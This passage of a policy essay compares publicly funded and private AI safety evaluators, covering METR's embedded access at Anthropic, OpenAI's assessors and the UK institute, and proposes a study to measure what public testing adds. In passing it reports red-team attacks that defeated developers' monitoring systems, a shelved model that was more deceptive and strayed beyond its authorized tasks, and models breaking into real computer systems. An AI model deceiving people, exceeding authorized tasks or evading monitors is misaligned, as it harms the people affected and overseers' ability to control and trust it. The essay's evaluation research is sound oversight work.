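Both studies counted papers, but companies do much of their safety work without writing papers about it. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, where developers report many of their tests. They also didn't record who paid for the university research, so their figures can't show that public money filled the gap. Both counts end before the incidents of 2026 and Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work, so a new count might give quite different results.

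More grants might not help much with the neglected subjects. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the records of how people use their products and rarely share them. A government could help more by requiring companies to share those records with researchers than by funding another study without them.

### Evaluators with private money

The nonprofit METR has done much of what a public institute does. It became independent in 2023, the same year the British and American institutes began. Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. One was Meta, which doesn't appear in the UK institute's list of tests.

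According to METR's publication list, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published this work in March 2026, four months before the UK institute reported its own attempts to defeat developers' monitors. METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on September 22, while the UK institute seems to have had no pre-release access.

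Money is less of an obstacle than it was. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the maximum Congress could give the US center for the year. The commitments may cover several years, but METR is no longer a small charity that a government could easily outspend.

In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company supplied equipment and office space to six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can't veto their conclusions (Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

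METR's staff began work in August. Over eleven weeks they did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early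 warning threshold for automated research. Readers can see that METR and Anthropic may disagree about the threshold, but can't fully check who is right.

METR had published a blunter review two weeks earlier, under weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

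The difference probably reflects what the evaluators had seen more than Anthropic's attitude to criticism. An evaluator with deep access bases more of its findings on commercial secrets, so a company has more to remove from the final report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their agreements are narrower than Altman's promise.

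Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Its staff will have six weeks with a few models and some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

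Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under one of the more restrictive terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

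Critics said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

| | UK institute | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Varies by agreement; includes some unreleased models and safeguards | Internal tools, data and interviews | Selected models, tests and records |
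| Source of money | Mostly government | Donors; free use of models from Anthropic | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs |
| Publication | Own reports, but must protect company and state secrets | No company veto; some redactions | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Secret government information | Available to cleared staff | Not part of the announced arrangement | Not part of the announced terms |
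| Power to compel the company | None | None | None |

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The UK institute recruits from the same companies, so some of its staff probably have similar ties. The more serious objection is that METR is too small and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. The UK institute has far more people, but it lost access to Anthropic's new models that same month and had no power to get it back.

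### What companies find for themselves

On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters cited the Wall Street Journal, which had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

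OpenAI gave up its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed the company's own tests, so publicly funded testing isn't necessary for every important safety decision. But OpenAI may have made those tests harder because of the UK institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra, or because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could settle much of this by saying when and why it wrote the tests.

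Companies can also take a long time to find their own mistakes. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company might well find a flaw without outside help, but by then attackers could have had most of a year to use it.

Private evaluators can have an effect before they find anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. While collecting transcripts in August for a planned review by METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

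The UK institute's influence on Anthropic that summer is harder to separate from other causes. Anthropic had already disclosed its first three incidents when the institute published its incident report on August 4. At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made since July and discussed both sets of incidents together. Anthropic would probably have made many of those changes without the British report. But in October it published a separate study of the British case, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which it couldn't have done if the institute's test hadn't gone wrong.

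### What only a government can add

Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, supports the argument that public bodies can draw on secrets nobody else has. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that they had developed a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic had begun using it on conversations with Claude. A charity without security clearances couldn't have supplied the agency's knowledge of which questions are dangerous.

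Secret knowledge seems to have mattered less in the better-known cases. OpenAI's account of the flaws the US center found in ChatGPT Agent doesn't suggest that finding them required classified information. The UK institute used OpenAI's own policies to define biological misuse. Private experts with the same access could probably have found many of the same flaws, and Anthropic already uses SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks. But companies and governments are least likely to publish findings that depended on secrets, so the public cases may understate what governments contribute.

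Governments may also be better at protecting what developers share. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had taken nothing sensitive. The UK institute can call on the National Cyber Security Centre, but it still had a failure of its own in July.

Public money can also pay for better ways of measuring risk, which every developer and evaluator could use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A company that invents such a method bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so companies will tend to spend too little on this research. Charities can pay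 for it too, but a government can support it for decades without repeatedly having to persuade a few donors.

### Paying for the companies' tests

Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to find faults in the products of such rich companies. The UK institute's £66 million budget (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) is slightly less than Anthropic took in each day in the first half of 2026. Manufacturers of other dangerous products generally have to pay for their own safety tests. If a government does this work for free, developers may do less of it themselves.

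To use invented numbers, suppose a developer plans 5,000 hours of safety testing and a public institute offers another 1,000. If the developer then cuts its own plan by 600 hours, the public has paid for 1,000 hours of testing but added only 400. Nobody knows how large this effect is for AI. OpenAI's own extensive testing of its biological safeguards shows that public help didn't entirely replace private effort, but OpenAI might have done more without that help.

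Even when a publicly funded test only replaces one the developer would have run, officials learn directly what the model can do, when they might otherwise have to take the developer's word for it. A company that pays its own evaluator can also choose a lenient one, which is presumably part of why METR and Transluce refuse payment.

A levy would deal with both problems. Developers would pay a small share of their revenue into a public fund, and the government would choose the testers. At its revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone could cover the UK institute's whole budget with a levy of less than 0.3%. The levy should pay for work that every developer needs done, such as testing its safeguards before release. Taxpayers have a stronger reason to pay for secret work on weapons and for research that no developer would use for years.

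### A study that could measure influence

Researchers could measure much of this influence with records that developers and testers already keep, plus a second team of testers. Before opening each publicly funded report, the developer would make a dated list of the flaws it already knew about and when it planned to fix them. It could then give an outsider a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the list. The list could stay secret until the researchers needed to check it.

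Meanwhile, a private team would test a copy of the same system for the same number of hours without seeing the public findings. It would need to keep working on the unfixed version in a secure environment, because it could not find a flaw that the developer had already repaired. The date the private team found the same flaw would provide an estimate of when someone else would have reported it.

The invented results below are for four public reports, all sent on March 1. The third column gives the date the private team found each flaw.

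| Flaw | On the developer's sealed list? | Private team | Developer's response | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes; fix planned for March 10 | March 15 | Fixed March 8 | 2 days |
| B | No | April 30 | Fixed March 5 | 60 days |
| C | No | Not found by September 1 | Fixed March 20 | At least 165 days |
| D | No | March 20 | Declined to fix | None |

For flaw B, the calculation assumes that the developer would have taken the same four days to respond to the private report, fixing the flaw on May 4. Researchers would also rerun each attack on the next model to see whether the fix had lasted.

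The overlap between the teams would help estimate how many flaws both had missed. Suppose the public team finds 12 flaws, the private team finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The private team found half of the public team's flaws, so it may have found about half of all the flaws there are, which gives

(12 × 15) / 6 = 30

The teams found 21 different flaws between them, so about 9 would remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

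A developer might also respond faster to a government than to a charity. To test this, researchers could toss a coin whenever a government team and a charity team find the same flaw, and send the report under the name of the team that wins the toss. This wouldn't delay any fix. They could then compare how often and how quickly the developer acted on each kind of report.

A single company wouldn't provide enough data. With 12 reports, if half described flaws that the developer didn't know about, the 95% margin of error would be about 28 percentage points. With 100 reports, it would be about 10. The UK institute sent OpenAI roughly a dozen reports in four months of 2025, so three developers receiving reports at that rate would provide about 100 a year. Careful companies would again be the most likely to take part, and their staff might log flaws more diligently if they knew the flaws were being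 counted.

The UK institute could start with the three models released on September 22, apparently without a British test. It could now run the tests it would have run then and ask Anthropic and OpenAI which of the flaws it finds they already knew about. Three models would give only a rough answer, but Opus 5.5 would be especially useful because METR tested it before release. If the institute found a serious flaw that both METR and Anthropic had missed, that would be good evidence of what the public test would have added.
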